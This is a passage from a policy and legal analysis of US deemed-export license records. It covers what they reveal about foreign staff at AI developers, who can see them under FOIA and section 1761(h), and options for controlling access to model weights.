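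It's hard to say whether 1.2 percent is too low. The visa figures may count some people more than once, because employers file a new petition to extend a worker's stay. Also, an engineer from country A who writes accounting software needs a visa but almost certainly not an export license.

The Commerce Department argued that its deemed-export licensing numbers were about right because roughly 0.3 percent of ordinary exports also need a license. GAO replied that the department hadn't explained why the two proportions should match. There is no obvious reason they should, since the deemed-export proportion depends on what foreign engineers work on, while the proportion for ordinary exports depends on what American companies sell abroad.

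GAO called these visa holders a "pool of risk" but did not claim that all of them needed licenses. It recommended that the department find out how many should have had one, perhaps by checking a sample of visas in fields such as computing. This would have let the government estimate how complete its records were. The department agreed but never did it, and GAO eventually closed the recommendation as not implemented.

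A check might well have found a fair number of missing licenses, because government officials and most of the 33 organizations GAO met with said that many small and mid-size companies didn't know about the requirement. They mentioned biotechnology companies in particular. A small AI startup with no export lawyer probably has more in common with those companies than with a large chipmaker.

The government had also become less likely to notice a missing license. By fiscal year 2009, the Commerce Department was screening only 150 visa applications from abroad, and it referred one of them to a field office. Officials said following up specific leads produced better investigations, but they gave GAO no documentation of this. In 2006, the department had started a program to monitor license conditions, but it dropped the program after fiscal year 2007, citing its budget and other priorities.

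According to GAO, the department later took steps to monitor license conditions and to use immigration data in its enforcement screening. But it hadn't assessed where the risks were, so it may have been looking at the wrong employers or the wrong data. GAO's other recommendation in 2011 was that the department report its progress to Congress, which it never did.

### Licenses that nobody needed

Licensing records can also include people who didn't need a license. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) had long assumed that its work was exempt as fundamental research. After a Commerce Department presentation in 2007, it began to worry about the foreign scientists in its new high-security laboratories. It asked the department for guidance in April 2008. According to NIH officials, the department told it to apply for licenses.

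GAO found that NIH filed 37 license applications between August 2008 and December 2009, and that the Commerce Department approved 28 and returned nine. The department also asked NIH why foreign scientists had worked in its laboratories without licenses. In December 2009, a Commerce official told NIH that it could claim the exemption after all, although the regulation had not changed.

NIH scientists without one of those 28 licenses in 2009 could still have had lawful access, which an outsider could not have seen from the licenses. Similarly, if one AI developer has twenty licenses and another has none, the first developer's lawyers may simply be more cautious about when to apply.

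### The audit of universities

GAO's *Export Controls* (2022) examined how agencies decide which universities to warn about unauthorized technology transfers. More than two million foreign students and scholars studied at American universities in 2019. In fiscal years 2016 to 2020, BIS enforcement agents made 68 outreach visits to universities, and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) made 186.

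BIS hadn't worked out which universities were most at risk. Its field offices relied on local knowledge, investigative leads and tips from other agencies, and officials in three of the five offices GAO interviewed said they lacked the staff and tools for a more systematic analysis. ICE and the FBI had each based their priorities on a single risk factor, which GAO withheld from the public version of its report.

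GAO made eight recommendations, mainly that the three agencies consider more risk factors, review them regularly and share the results with their field offices. According to GAO, the agencies implemented all eight. In June 2022, for example, BIS identified three risk factors, used them to pick 20 universities and assigned an agent to each. Since September 2024, it has had a procedure for reviewing the factors every year.

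This outreach may lead universities to apply for more of the licenses they need, but it doesn't measure how many needed licenses are missing. Officials also told GAO that export controls don't cover most university research, and that foreign adversaries mainly target uncontrolled work. So most of the research that worries these officials would produce no license file even if every university followed the rules.

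### What employers certify on the visa petition

The government collects one piece of information about export licensing even when nobody applies for a license. To hire a foreign worker on many kinds of temporary visa, an employer files Form I-129 with US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), and Part 6 of that form deals with export controls. BIS and the State Department's office for military exports (DDTC) explained Part 6 in a 2011 fact sheet, *Revised Form I-129 Form Requires Petitioners Certify Compliance with Export Controls*.

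The employer certifies that it has reviewed the export rules and checks one of two boxes to state either that it doesn't need a license to release its technology to the worker, or that it does and will withhold the controlled technology until it has permission.

The requirement took effect on February 20, 2011, according to AILA's *Telecon Recap*, a summary by the American Immigration Lawyers Association of a conversation with the Commerce Department. It covers petitions for four visa classes:

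- H-1B, for specialty occupations
- H-1B1, a similar visa for citizens of Chile and Singapore
- L-1, for transfers within a company
- O-1A, for people with extraordinary ability in fields such as science and business

Some employers use a questionnaire to decide which box to check. The University of Arizona's *I-129 Export Control Checklist* (2025) asks, for instance, whether the worker will have access to controlled technology or encryption code. If every answer is no, the department certifies that no license is required. Otherwise, the form goes to the university's export control office.

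These answers would usefully supplement the licensing records, but they have gaps too. Employers don't complete Part 6 for other visa classes, so an AI developer could take on an intern with a student visa without certifying anything. Employers also answer before the job begins. A researcher who starts out training models and moves to the chip team a year later may need a license nobody expected when the company filed the petition.

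The first box also covers very different situations. An AI developer would presumably check it for a pretraining researcher whose work isn't on the control list, a chip designer covered by an exclusion, and a security engineer covered by a license exception. A company that misunderstood the rules would check it too. The version of the form that GAO reproduced didn't require an ECCN or an explanation, and the second box didn't distinguish between Commerce and State Department licenses.

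Officials hoped the form would help with enforcement. A false certification would rarely prove that a company meant to break export law, but prosecutors could use it to support a false-statement charge. However, USCIS said in 2010 that it couldn't track the answers electronically. If that is still true, any petition data the agency releases would omit the answers, and someone would have to read the individual forms to find them. GAO's later account of how the Commerce Department uses immigration data doesn't mention the Part 6 answers.

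### How many licenses there are

Between fiscal years 2004 and 2009, the Commerce Department approved 4,101 deemed-export licenses covering 3,985 people, according to GAO. The two counts differ because some licenses covered ten or more employees and some employees needed several licenses for different technologies. Fifty-five percent of the people were from Country A.

GAO broke the licenses down by category of technology but not by ECCN. Computers made up 32 percent, telecommunications and information security 26 percent, and electronics 25 percent. These categories are too broad to show how many people had licenses for, say, the processor-core technology under 3E002.

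These figures are more than fifteen years old, and BIS's annual report for fiscal year 2025 doesn't update them. The report gives only a total of license applications for 2025, with no separate count for deemed exports and therefore no breakdown by nationality or ECCN. Deemed exports made up almost 10 percent of approved licenses in 2001, but applying that share to the 2025 total would be little more than a guess. BIS has since excluded the technology for advanced AI chips from deemed-export licensing and added controls on other technology.

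### Companies that released technology without a license

Enforcement cases are the clearest evidence that some licenses are missing. GAO found 16 deemed-export investigations that ended in penalties in fiscal years 2004 to 2009. The Commerce Department fined 14 companies a total of about $2.3 million for releasing controlled technology to nationals of 25 countries. GAO didn't name the companies or explain how investigators found them.

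The largest fine was $560,000, for a company that released technical data to a foreign national without authorization. In criminal cases involving nationals of the same country, the department imposed fines of $517,000 for unlicensed releases of technology on the Commerce Control List. One company and two people also lost the right to export for 20 years.

The fourth premise isn't strictly true, since some foreign nationals received technology without the required license. But we can't tell from 16 cases in six years how common this is. Officials said penalties were few partly because a criminal conviction requires proof that a company willfully broke the rules, which is hard to establish. The number of penalties also depends on how hard the government looks for violations, and the government had cut its screening of visa applications during those years.

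Export enforcement has become much tougher since then. BIS imposed $108 million in administrative penalties in 2025, up from $10 million in 2024. Most of the 2025 total was a $95 million penalty on Cadence Design Systems for exporting chip-design software and hardware to restricted parties in China. The other cases BIS highlights in its annual report also involve exports abroad, and its enforcement summary gives no separate total for deemed exports.

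Larger penalties probably make companies more careful about deemed exports too, but an unlicensed release inside an office is harder to catch than an unlicensed shipment. A shipment to China usually leaves invoices and customs records, whereas an engineer can explain a chip design to a colleague without leaving any record.

### What a missing license can mean

Suppose an outsider picks a Chinese-born employee of an AI developer in California and finds no deemed-export license. There are at least six possible explanations:

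| Explanation | Example | Does the person have access? |
|---|---|---|
| They aren't a foreign person | A researcher with a green card | Perhaps |
| The technology needs no license | A pretraining researcher who works with training code and model weights | Yes |
| An exclusion applies | A designer of an advanced AI chip | Yes |
| A license exception applies | A security engineer who works with encryption source code | Yes |
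| The employer is withholding the technology | A processor-core designer whose application is pending, or whom BIS has refused | No |
| The employer is breaking the rules | A processor-core designer whose employer never applied | Yes |

An outsider who searches only for granted licenses gets the same result in all six cases. To tell the cases apart, the outsider would need to know the person's immigration status and job, how the technology is classified, and whether the person actually had access. The employer holds most of this information.

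How much can be inferred from a missing license also depends on the technology. Model weights, for example, generally don't need a deemed-export license now. If an outsider thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a Chinese citizen on a work visa can open a model's weights, finding no license leaves that estimate at 50 percent, because the person wouldn't have one with or without access.

For processor-core technology under 3E002, the search is more informative. Suppose the outsider again starts with a 50 percent estimate of the chance of access. If employers get the required license in nine out of ten cases, finding no license lowers that estimate to about 9 percent. If they get it only half the time, the estimate falls to about 33 percent. Nobody knows which compliance rate is closer to the truth, because the Commerce Department never carried out the check that GAO recommended in 2011.

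## Who outside the licensing agencies may see the records

Most outsiders cannot see the license files. The Export Control Reform Act keeps them confidential, and two appeals courts let the Commerce Department withhold similar records under its predecessor. Congress can get the files, though, and a company is probably free to show its own licenses to an auditor.

### What the confidentiality clause covers

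The confidentiality clause, section 1761(h) of the Act (*§ 4820. Enforcement* in the U.S. Code), covers information that a company submits or the government obtains in connection with a license application. It lists applications, licenses and license determinations, and it extends to reporting requirements and investigations. The government must withhold all of this from the public unless the Secretary of Commerce decides that releasing it is in the national interest.

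A journalist might ask BIS whether an AI developer has a license for a particular Chinese chip designer. The confidentiality clause covers the developer's letter, the designer's résumé, the government's decision to approve or refuse, and the annual reports on the designer's visa and job. Even if there is no license, BIS has some reason not to say so, because if it did, people could infer from its silence in other cases that a license exists.

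The Secretary could publish the file under the national-interest exception. But the clause doesn't define the national interest or include a procedure for outsiders to request a release, so the journalist can ask for the file but can't compel the Secretary to release it.

The journalist could also request the records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which gives anyone a right to federal agencies' records unless one of nine exemptions applies. Exemption 3 protects records that another statute makes confidential. That statute must either leave the agency no discretion over withholding, set criteria for withholding, or refer to particular types of material to be withheld. According to a Department of Justice guide, any such statute that Congress passed after the OPEN FOIA Act of 2009 must also cite Exemption 3. Section 1761(h) cites it, and the department's July 2026 list of qualifying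 statutes includes the section.

Once a statute qualifies under Exemption 3, the only remaining issue is whether it protects the kind of record requested, and a license application is plainly protected. The journalist therefore can't win by showing that the public would benefit from seeing the file.

### Cuba licenses and an expired law

The confidentiality clause is more specific than it used to be. In 1978, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that the version in the Export Administration Act of 1969 was too broad for Exemption 3 because it covered any "information obtained" under the Act. Congress responded with section 12(c) of the Export Administration Act of 1979, according to the D.C. Circuit's *Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control v. United States Department of Commerce* (2003). Section 12(c) protected information that the government obtained to consider license applications,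 or that concerned those applications, and it had the same national-interest exception as today's clause.

The Eleventh Circuit's *Times Publishing Company v. United States Department of Commerce* (2001) dealt with a request much like one an outsider might make about AI developers. Two newspaper publishers wanted the names of everyone who had received a license to export to Cuba from 1996 to 1999, and the goods and services each license covered. They accepted that section 12(c) applied to this information, but argued that no statute protected the records when they requested them, because the 1979 Act had expired almost five years earlier, in August 1994.

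A trial judge in Florida agreed with the publishers, but the Eleventh Circuit reversed. Congress had made the Act temporary to ensure regular review, and had let the President keep the export rules in force during any lapse. In November 2000 it renewed the Act, partly to confirm that the records were confidential. The court thought it would be "truly nonsensical" to protect records from before and after the lapse but release identical ones from the years between. It also cited a 1987 decision in which another appeals court treated applicants' names as confidential, so the publishers couldn't get even a list of license holders.

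The Wisconsin Project, a group that works against the spread of nuclear weapons, made a more detailed request in July 1999. It asked who had applied since the start of 1995 to export to China, India, Israel, Pakistan and Russia, who would receive each item, what the item's ECCN and value were, and what each reviewing agency had recommended. The Commerce Department supplied totals for each country and withheld much of the rest. The D.C. Circuit upheld the withholding by two votes to one, for much the same reasons as the Eleventh Circuit.

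Judge Randolph dissented, arguing that Exemption 3 requires a statute and that an expired one doesn't count, regardless of what Congress once intended or the President orders. That seems the more natural reading of the exemption, but it would have exposed information that companies had submitted on a form that said section 12(c) protected it.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, later used this argument in a California case over license applications from a lapse in the export-control statute, and won at least part of the case. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Reply Brief for Defendant-Appellant* (2015) cited the two appeals decisions against the argument.

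The 2018 Act has no expiry date, so the argument about the lapse doesn't work for new files. Even Randolph accepted that section 12(c) would have qualified under Exemption 3 if it had still been law. The lapse might matter for older files, but few of those would concern people who work on today's AI models.

### A limit on what BIS can withhold

BIS was less successful in a recent case under the 2018 Act. In September 2023, the law firm Husch Blackwell asked for the proposal behind BIS's decision to put the firm's client, the Chinese memory-chip company YMTC, on the Entity List. BIS found 553 pages and at first withheld all of them. It later released ten pages in full and parts of another 124, then seven more.

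BIS relied partly on section 1761(h) to withhold the documents. In a February 2024 letter, Husch Blackwell (2024) argued that the proposal didn't fit any of the clause's categories because it was unrelated to a license application, a classification request or an investigation of the company. According to WorldECR's *US court rejects BIS bid to withhold Entity List documents* (2025), Judge John Bates ruled in October 2025 that BIS had taken "too expansive a view" of the clause. The list of categories isn't exhaustive, but other information has to come from a similar operation or activity to be covered.

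Bates couldn't tell whether the documents contained protected information, so he refused to rule for either side and didn't order BIS to release them. The Department of Justice's list also cites an April 2026 decision in the same case, so the court has presumably accepted that the clause can justify withholding at least some records.

None of this is likely to help someone who wants a deemed-export file, because the clause lists license applications first. It might help someone who wants a policy document, such as a BIS study of whether AI developers understand the deemed-export rule. The requester would learn something about how well the system works, but not whether a particular researcher has a license.

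### Names and privacy

Even without section 1761(h), an outsider would have trouble getting the names of foreign employees. FOIA's Exemption 6 protects personnel, medical and "similar files" if releasing them would be a "clearly unwarranted invasion of personal privacy". In *Department of State v. Washington Post* (1982), the Supreme Court held that "similar files" could include records of whether two Iranians held American passports. A deemed-export file contains passport details, family information and military history, so it qualifies much more clearly as a "similar file".

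Under Exemption 6, a court weighs the person's privacy against the public interest in seeing what the government is doing. An outsider could argue that the public should be able to check how carefully BIS vets people with access to sensitive technology. That argument is reasonable for releasing the dates, ECCNs and decisions, but weaker for names, because the public can learn how often BIS refuses applications without knowing whom it refused.

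Removing names from the records wouldn't always hide people's identities. If a record described a Chinese citizen who finished a doctorate in 2025 and joined a team of eight chip designers in May 2026, colleagues would recognize the person, and a stranger could probably find them online. Records from small AI companies would be the hardest to anonymize.

The privacy exemption matters most if the first barrier no longer applies. For example, if the Secretary decided that releasing some licensing records was in the national interest, BIS could still have good grounds for removing the names.

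Journalists have essentially the same right to records as everyone else, apart from some advantages on fees. A journalist is more likely to learn about a license from someone at the company than from a records request. The engineer the license covers will usually know about it, but may have signed a confidentiality agreement and has reason not to upset the employer sponsoring their visa.

### What Congress can ask for

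Congressional committees have much better access. Under section 1761(h), the Commerce Department must give export licensing information to any committee or subcommittee with appropriate jurisdiction whose chair or senior minority member requests it, so either party can get the information without the other's support.

The chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee could ask BIS for every deemed-export file from one AI developer. The files would identify the foreign nationals the developer had named, the technology it wanted to show them and the government's decisions. The committee would still have to ask the developer about its pretraining researchers, who usually have no files.

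Neither the committee nor any of its members may disclose information that a company submitted in confidence unless the full committee determines that withholding it is contrary to the national interest. A member who wants to name a researcher in a speech would need that determination first.

Congress added a regular report in August 2025. Under the U.S. Congress' *Maintaining American Superiority by Improving Export Control Transparency Act* (2025), also known as H.R. 1316, the Commerce Department must report at least once a year to the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Banking Committee. For each license application that the law covers, the report must give:

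- the applicant
- the item, including its ECCN and the reason for control
- the end user's name and location
- an estimate of the value
- the date of the application and the decision on it

It must also include the results of end-use checks, in which officials verify what happened to an item, and aggregate statistics on the applications. Everything except the aggregate statistics is exempt from public disclosure, but the law doesn't require the department to publish those statistics.

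The report covers only applications for "covered entities." A covered entity must be an organization in a Country Group D:5 country and be on either the Entity List or the Military End-User List, another BIS list of restricted parties. A Chinese citizen who works for an American developer in San Francisco meets neither condition, so the report would leave out the developer's applications for its ordinary staff.

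A few exceptions are possible. If a developer applies for a license to show its code to a visiting researcher from a listed Chinese university, BIS would probably treat the university as the recipient. The application might then belong in the report, although it is unclear under the law whether the researcher's name would appear.

The first report was due by August 19, 2026. No public announcement of it seems to have appeared by early December. The department may have missed the deadline, which depended on available funding, or it may have delivered a mostly confidential report without announcing it.

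### The chip licenses that a committee published

Congressional committees sometimes publish licensing information. On November 19, 2026, Brian Mast, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released records of applications to sell Nvidia and AMD chips to China. The committee called this the most detailed public disclosure in the history of the Export Control Reform Act (*Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License*, 2026).

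The companies had asked to sell 3.4 million chips, and BIS had approved 879,868. According to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026), the approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and its subsidiaries and 75,000 for Alibaba. The records therefore listed recipients and quantities, which the Wisconsin Project could not get for earlier exports.

The press release cites Mast's authority under the Act and doesn't mention a vote. The committee may have voted without announcing it, or Mast may have thought that the restriction on confidential submissions didn't apply. If a chair can publish such records without a committee vote, companies have less protection than the wording of section 1761(h) suggests.

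Approvals can easily be mistaken for completed transfers. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reported that the approvals dated from December 2025 to May 2026 and were labeled "Approved, not shipped." Anyone who took the total as the number of chips in China could have been badly wrong, and reading a list of approved deemed-export licenses as a list of people with access could be the same mistake.

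Readers could also misjudge what officials knew when they approved a license. *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026), a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, noted that all four Chinese companies the committee highlighted are on the Pentagon's list of alleged military-backed companies. But Inquisitr pointed out that the Pentagon added some of the approved buyers to that list only after BIS had cleared their licenses. Similarly, if an engineer took a job with a restricted company two years after BIS approved their license, that wouldn't show that BIS had made a mistake.

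A committee could presumably publish deemed-export records by the same route, but it would have more reason to hesitate, because the release could disclose individual engineers' names and nationalities. Those engineers may have done nothing wrong, and they can do much less about bad publicity than a company like Tencent, which has a press office.

### GAO, inspectors general and other agencies

GAO also has access to licensing information, subject to the general limits on its right to agency records. It may disclose information that a company submitted in confidence, or that identifies an individual, only to Congress. GAO can therefore report publicly how many people had licenses, as it did in 2011, but not who they were. A congressional committee, unlike GAO, can vote to publish confidential information.

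The Commerce Department's inspector general can examine the department's files, and has used that access to review a sample of licenses for China. The inspector general is therefore one of the few people who could check how carefully BIS had vetted one developer's staff. But the inspector general is part of the department, so section 1761(h) presumably also limits what the office can publish, and outsiders would have to rely on its conclusions.

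Other parts of the government can get the files too. Agencies that enforce export law must share relevant information with each other, and the department may share it with other federal agencies case by case. For instance, a federal office that evaluates AI developers' security could ask BIS which foreign employees have licenses, but BIS could refuse.

### Foreign governments

Section 1761(h) gives foreign governments no right to the files. It protects information that the United States receives or provides under an international agreement, so an exchange between governments wouldn't make a file public. The clause prohibits public disclosure, so it probably allows the United States to share a file with an ally in confidence.

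Before using an American developer's model in a sensitive system, the British government might want to know whether the developer's Chinese staff have been through any government check. It could ask the US government, but the developer would probably answer sooner because it wants Britain's business. Britain could also make access to the relevant records a condition of the contract.

### What a company may show an auditor

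A private auditor has no more right to BIS's files than a journalist does, so the auditor would have to get the records from the company. Section 1761(h) is a little unclear about whether the company may provide them, because it requires information to be "withheld from public disclosure" but doesn't specify who has to withhold it.

The confidentiality clause most likely binds the government, not the exporter. It works through FOIA, which applies only to federal agencies. When Congress wanted to restrict others who receive the information, it named them: committees, their members and GAO staff. The regulation under the old section 12(c) likewise referred to information that the Commerce Department had obtained. The Eleventh Circuit explained that section 12(c) was meant to prevent releases that could damage exporters, so an exporter that shares its own license is giving up a protection that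 exists largely for its benefit.

Companies also seem to read the law this way. Nvidia, for example, told investors in August 2025 that the government had granted licenses for some of its Chinese customers.

Showing a license to one auditor who has promised to keep it confidential isn't public disclosure, even on a broader reading of the clause. One could argue for that reading because the clause also covers recordkeeping requirements, and companies keep export records. The application form in the Times Publishing case also carried the warning that "unauthorized disclosure is prohibited by law", without specifying whose disclosure. A careful company could ask BIS for an advisory opinion before publishing a license on its website.

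Privacy law is a bigger obstacle. The California Consumer Privacy Act has covered employees' data since 2023, and it treats citizenship and immigration status as sensitive. A developer in California would need to tell its staff how it uses this information, and it would be wise to limit what the auditor receives and how the auditor may use it. Staff in London have separate protections under British data law.

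Contracts can also limit disclosure. If a chip designer works with technology from an outside supplier, the developer may have promised the supplier not to share technical details. If the letter of explanation contains controlled design information and the auditor is a foreign person, showing the auditor the letter could itself be a deemed export.

The documents differ a lot in how useful they are and how hard they would be to share:

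| Document | What the auditor could learn | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| License and conditions | Which technology the government approved for this person, and until when | Names a foreign employee |
| Letter of explanation | The limits of the person's planned access | May contain a supplier's secrets or controlled technology |
| Résumé | What the government knew about the person | Highly personal, and the auditor rarely needs it |
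| Technology control plan | How the company intended to restrict access | Could help someone who wants to steal the technology |
| Access logs | Whether the person opened the controlled files | May reveal what other employees work on |

For most purposes, the auditor would not need the résumé. The company could replace each name with a number and let the auditor check a few of the numbers against the original documents at the company's office. The auditor could then report, for instance, that all six Chinese citizens with access to a processor core had current licenses, without identifying any of them.

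The auditor also has to know that the company has shown them all its licensing records. A developer could produce twelve approvals and leave out two refusals. It would help to watch an employee log in to SNAP-R, BIS's licensing system, and open the full list of applications, although a subsidiary might have applied through a separate account. The auditor probably couldn't confirm with BIS that the records are complete, because section 1761(h) has no exception for applicant consent.

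## What the records would show about one developer, and how they could show more

An invented American AI developer illustrates how much anyone could learn from a complete set of license files. At this company, 100 people can read the model weights: 60 US citizens, 15 permanent residents and 25 people on work visas. Of the visa holders, 22 are permanent employees and three are short-term contractors. All 25 open the weights files as part of their work, none comes from Iran, Syria or North Korea, and the company follows the rules.

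The number of licenses the developer needs for access to its weights depends on which rules apply:

| Group | People | Today's rules | ECCN 4E091 as written | ECCN 4E091 without its carve-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US citizens | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Permanent residents | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Permanent employees on visas | 22 | 0 | 0 | Up to 22 |
| Short-term contractors on visas | 3 | 0 | Up to 3 | Up to 3 |
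| Total | 100 | 0 | Up to 3 | Up to 25 |

Today the developer needs no licenses for this access, because weights aren't on the control list. It might still hold a few for other work. If one of the 22 also needs a 3E002 license to design a processor core, an outsider who saw that license could easily mistake it for permission to read the weights.

BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) would have required licenses for at most the three contractors, because it excluded permanent regular employees of American companies. The exclusion might also have covered any contractor who was on the permanent staff of an American consulting firm.

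Without the carve-out, the developer would have to apply for licenses for all 25 people and keep them away from the weights until BIS approved the applications. Approval would take about two months at the average processing time for 2025. BIS might let them keep using weights they had already seen, as it did with chip technology in 2022, but they would need licenses for the next model. If BIS refused ten of the 25, 90 people could read the new weights, and 15 of those would have licenses.

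The same 100 people doing the same work could therefore result in zero, three or 25 licenses, depending on the rule. An outsider who saw the number rise from three to 25 might conclude that the developer had hired many foreign researchers, when only the rule had changed.

The 75 citizens and permanent residents would not appear in the license records under any of these rules, so even a full set of 25 licenses would not measure the risk they pose. Suppose one of the 100 people will steal the weights. If everyone is equally likely to be the thief, there is a 75 percent chance that the thief has no license file, even under the strictest rule. If each visa holder is three times as likely as each of the others, the chance is still 50 percent.

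### The license requirement of June 2026

The Commerce Department briefly imposed something close to the strictest version on Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. On June 12, 2026, it told the company to get a license before giving any foreign person its Mythos and Fable models, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Press reports said another American company had warned officials that users could get around the models' safeguards and use the models' hacking abilities.

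The department used an "is informed" letter. According to Lawfare, a website on law and national security, BIS can use such a letter to impose a license requirement on a company immediately, without asking for public comments. BIS sends the letter to the company instead of publishing a rule, so outsiders may not know that the requirement exists.

Anthropic turned the models off for all customers worldwide because it couldn't verify each user's nationality in real time (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). On June 26, a second letter exempted Anthropic's foreign staff, as well as certain trusted partners and their foreign staff, but only for Mythos 5. A few days later, the department withdrew the controls completely. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that neither model still needed a license, "including deemed export or deemed reexport"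 (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

The requirement probably produced very few deemed-export licenses, because it lasted less than three weeks and an application filed on the first day would have taken until mid-August at BIS's average speed. BIS may have moved faster in such a prominent case. Even so, an outsider who finds no license for a foreign researcher at Anthropic in 2026 can't conclude that the researcher had no access to the models.

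### Showing an auditor the licenses and the access list

The hypothetical developer could let an auditor see its licenses and its internal access list under a confidentiality agreement. This is the easiest available improvement because it needs no new law and probably no permission from BIS.

The access list would be much more useful than the licenses, since it covers all 100 people. With both, the auditor could go through the 25 visa holders and ask why each one does or doesn't have a license. If the developer says that a chip designer falls under an exclusion, the auditor could check that claim against the designs the person sees. The auditor could also spot an engineer who has access to a 3E002 processor core but no license, which BIS can't do from its own files.

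The main objection is that the developer controls the evidence. It chooses the auditor, probably pays the bill, and could edit the list beforehand. The auditor should therefore take the list directly from the servers that hold the weights, and ask where else the company stores them. The list also shows accounts rather than people, so eight engineers who share an emergency account might appear as a single line.

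An audit would let an auditor see the files and test whether they are complete, but everyone else would have to trust the auditor's conclusion. Because weights need no license, the auditor would learn who has access to them but would find no government decision about those people. For evidence of vetting, the auditor would have to look at the developer's own background checks, which could cover citizens as well as foreign nationals.

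### Getting a count from BIS

BIS could publish the number of deemed-export licenses each company has, or confirm a number that the company provides. Either way, the figure wouldn't depend on the company's word alone. If the developer hid two refusals from its auditor, the auditor would find out when BIS confirmed the total. A count also reveals much less about individuals than a file does.

However, published counts would be easy to misread. BIS would report zero weight-access licenses today for both the invented developer and a developer with no foreign staff. Adding licenses for chip work wouldn't help much, because a developer that designs processors would look more exposed to foreign nationals than one that doesn't, regardless of who can read its weights.

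Small numbers could also identify people. If a startup has one Chinese engineer and BIS reports that the company has one license for a Chinese national, the engineer's colleagues would know who holds that nationality and whose license it is. BIS could publish ranges instead, such as "fewer than five", but an auditor couldn't use a range to find a missing refusal.

Because of the confidentiality clause, BIS would also need a national-interest decision from the Secretary of Commerce or a change in the law. If Congress changes the law, it would do better to let BIS confirm the full list of applications to an auditor at the company's request. The auditor could then see any hidden refusals, and the public would not be given meaningless totals to compare.

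Under either version, the premise that outsiders can see the files would be only partly true. Weights would still need no license, and a count wouldn't establish anything definite about anyone's access or vetting. BIS also can't count applications that companies should have made but didn't, so the premise that the files are complete would remain untested.

### Access in return for reports

A general license could let the developer give all 25 visa holders access to the weights immediately, on condition that it regularly reports to BIS who they are. BIS would first have to control weights again, since a general license is only useful if the technology otherwise requires a license.

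The best argument for this approach is that the government would get a list without delaying anyone's work. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has accepted information in place of individual approval before. It did so in September 2024 for companies' existing Chinese staff who work on gate-all-around technology. Its November 2026 rule required licenses for advanced chips going to Brazil and four other countries, but waived them for American-headquartered companies that meet certain reporting requirements.

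The reports could even be better evidence of access than individual licenses, because they could include the dates when each person's access to the weights began and ended. But if the developer reports every six months and lists only its current staff, a contractor who starts in February and leaves in May might never appear. Each report should therefore list everyone who had access at any time during the reporting period.

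The weakness is that no official has to decide whether any of the 25 people should have access. BIS might check their names against intelligence, or it might just file the report. The developer could truthfully say that the government "knows about" all its foreign staff, and many people would take this to mean that the government had approved them. BIS could reduce this problem by keeping a right to object within, say, 30 days of a report. That would provide much of the protection of individual licensing without making every new researcher wait.

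Under this option, the technology would need a license, at least in the sense that access would depend on meeting BIS's terms. The files would probably also be more complete, because the developer could cover all its foreign staff in one report instead of remembering to apply for each of them. But the files would contain little about vetting, and outsiders still couldn't see them.

### Individual licenses for access to weights

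BIS could also put weights back on the control list without the carve-out and require a license for each of the 25 people. This is the only one of the four options that would require an official to decide on every foreign national before they got access. It would also give the government the best chance to use any intelligence it has about one of them.

BIS may not need a new law to do this. Mayer Brown suggested that BIS could publish a control in the 0Y521 category, the temporary class in § 742.6(a)(8), once it has identified the technical features of the models that concern it. Unlike the letter to Anthropic, such a control would apply to every developer whose models met the description, and outsiders could read the rule.

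The usual objection is the effect on hiring, but small developers might also struggle with the paperwork. Powers (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, warned that the Commerce Department is emphasizing enforcement while engaging less with industry. A startup unsure whether its contractor needs a license may therefore find it harder to get an answer, just as mistakes become riskier.

The department's legal authority is also in some doubt, mostly because of how it acted in June. The letter to Anthropic relied on a power to control emerging technologies and on a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown considered it unprecedented to use these grounds to require a license for every foreign person. The letter also treated querying a hosted model as a release, although BIS had said in advisory opinions that such remote use isn't an export. A bill in Congress,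 the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS doesn't already have it.

Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its platform on Fable 5, sued on June 23 to overturn the letter. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), the company argued that the government had exceeded its authority under the Export Control Reform Act. The department withdrew the controls a week later, so the court may never have to decide.

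Most of these doubts concern customers. A June 2026 essay on the Harvard Law Review blog argued that recent regulations point against treating access to Fable as a release, but it set aside Anthropic employees who use the weights directly. A rule limited to people who open the weights files would avoid most of the argument about remote access. BIS would still have to show that weights are technology, and Mayer Brown noted that the June letter never identified an item whose development, production or use required the models. The natural answer seems to be "use" of the model itself, but that is a bit circular if the weights are the model.

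For model weights, a carefully written control would establish that opening the weight files is a release and that the technology needs a license. The licensing files would then be better evidence of vetting, although they would still depend partly on the company's description of the job. Their completeness would depend on how many companies complied, and the public still couldn't see them. The licensing system would still not cover the developer's other 75 people.

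### The First Amendment objection

A license requirement for weights might also face a constitutional challenge, on the ground that people don't need the government's permission to speak. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein made a similar argument in the 1990s, when he challenged export controls that kept him from publishing his encryption program, Snuffle. As Lawfare recounted, a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, found the source code expressive enough for First Amendment protection. The full court withdrew that opinion and agreed to rehear the case, but before it ruled, the State Department settled and let Bernstein post the code. The panel's opinion has no legal force, but other courts have cited it widely.

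The argument seems weaker for weights, because nobody can read a trillion numbers to understand another person's ideas, as programmers do with source code. Bernstein also wanted to publish his work, whereas a deemed-export license would concern a company that keeps its weights secret from everyone but its staff.

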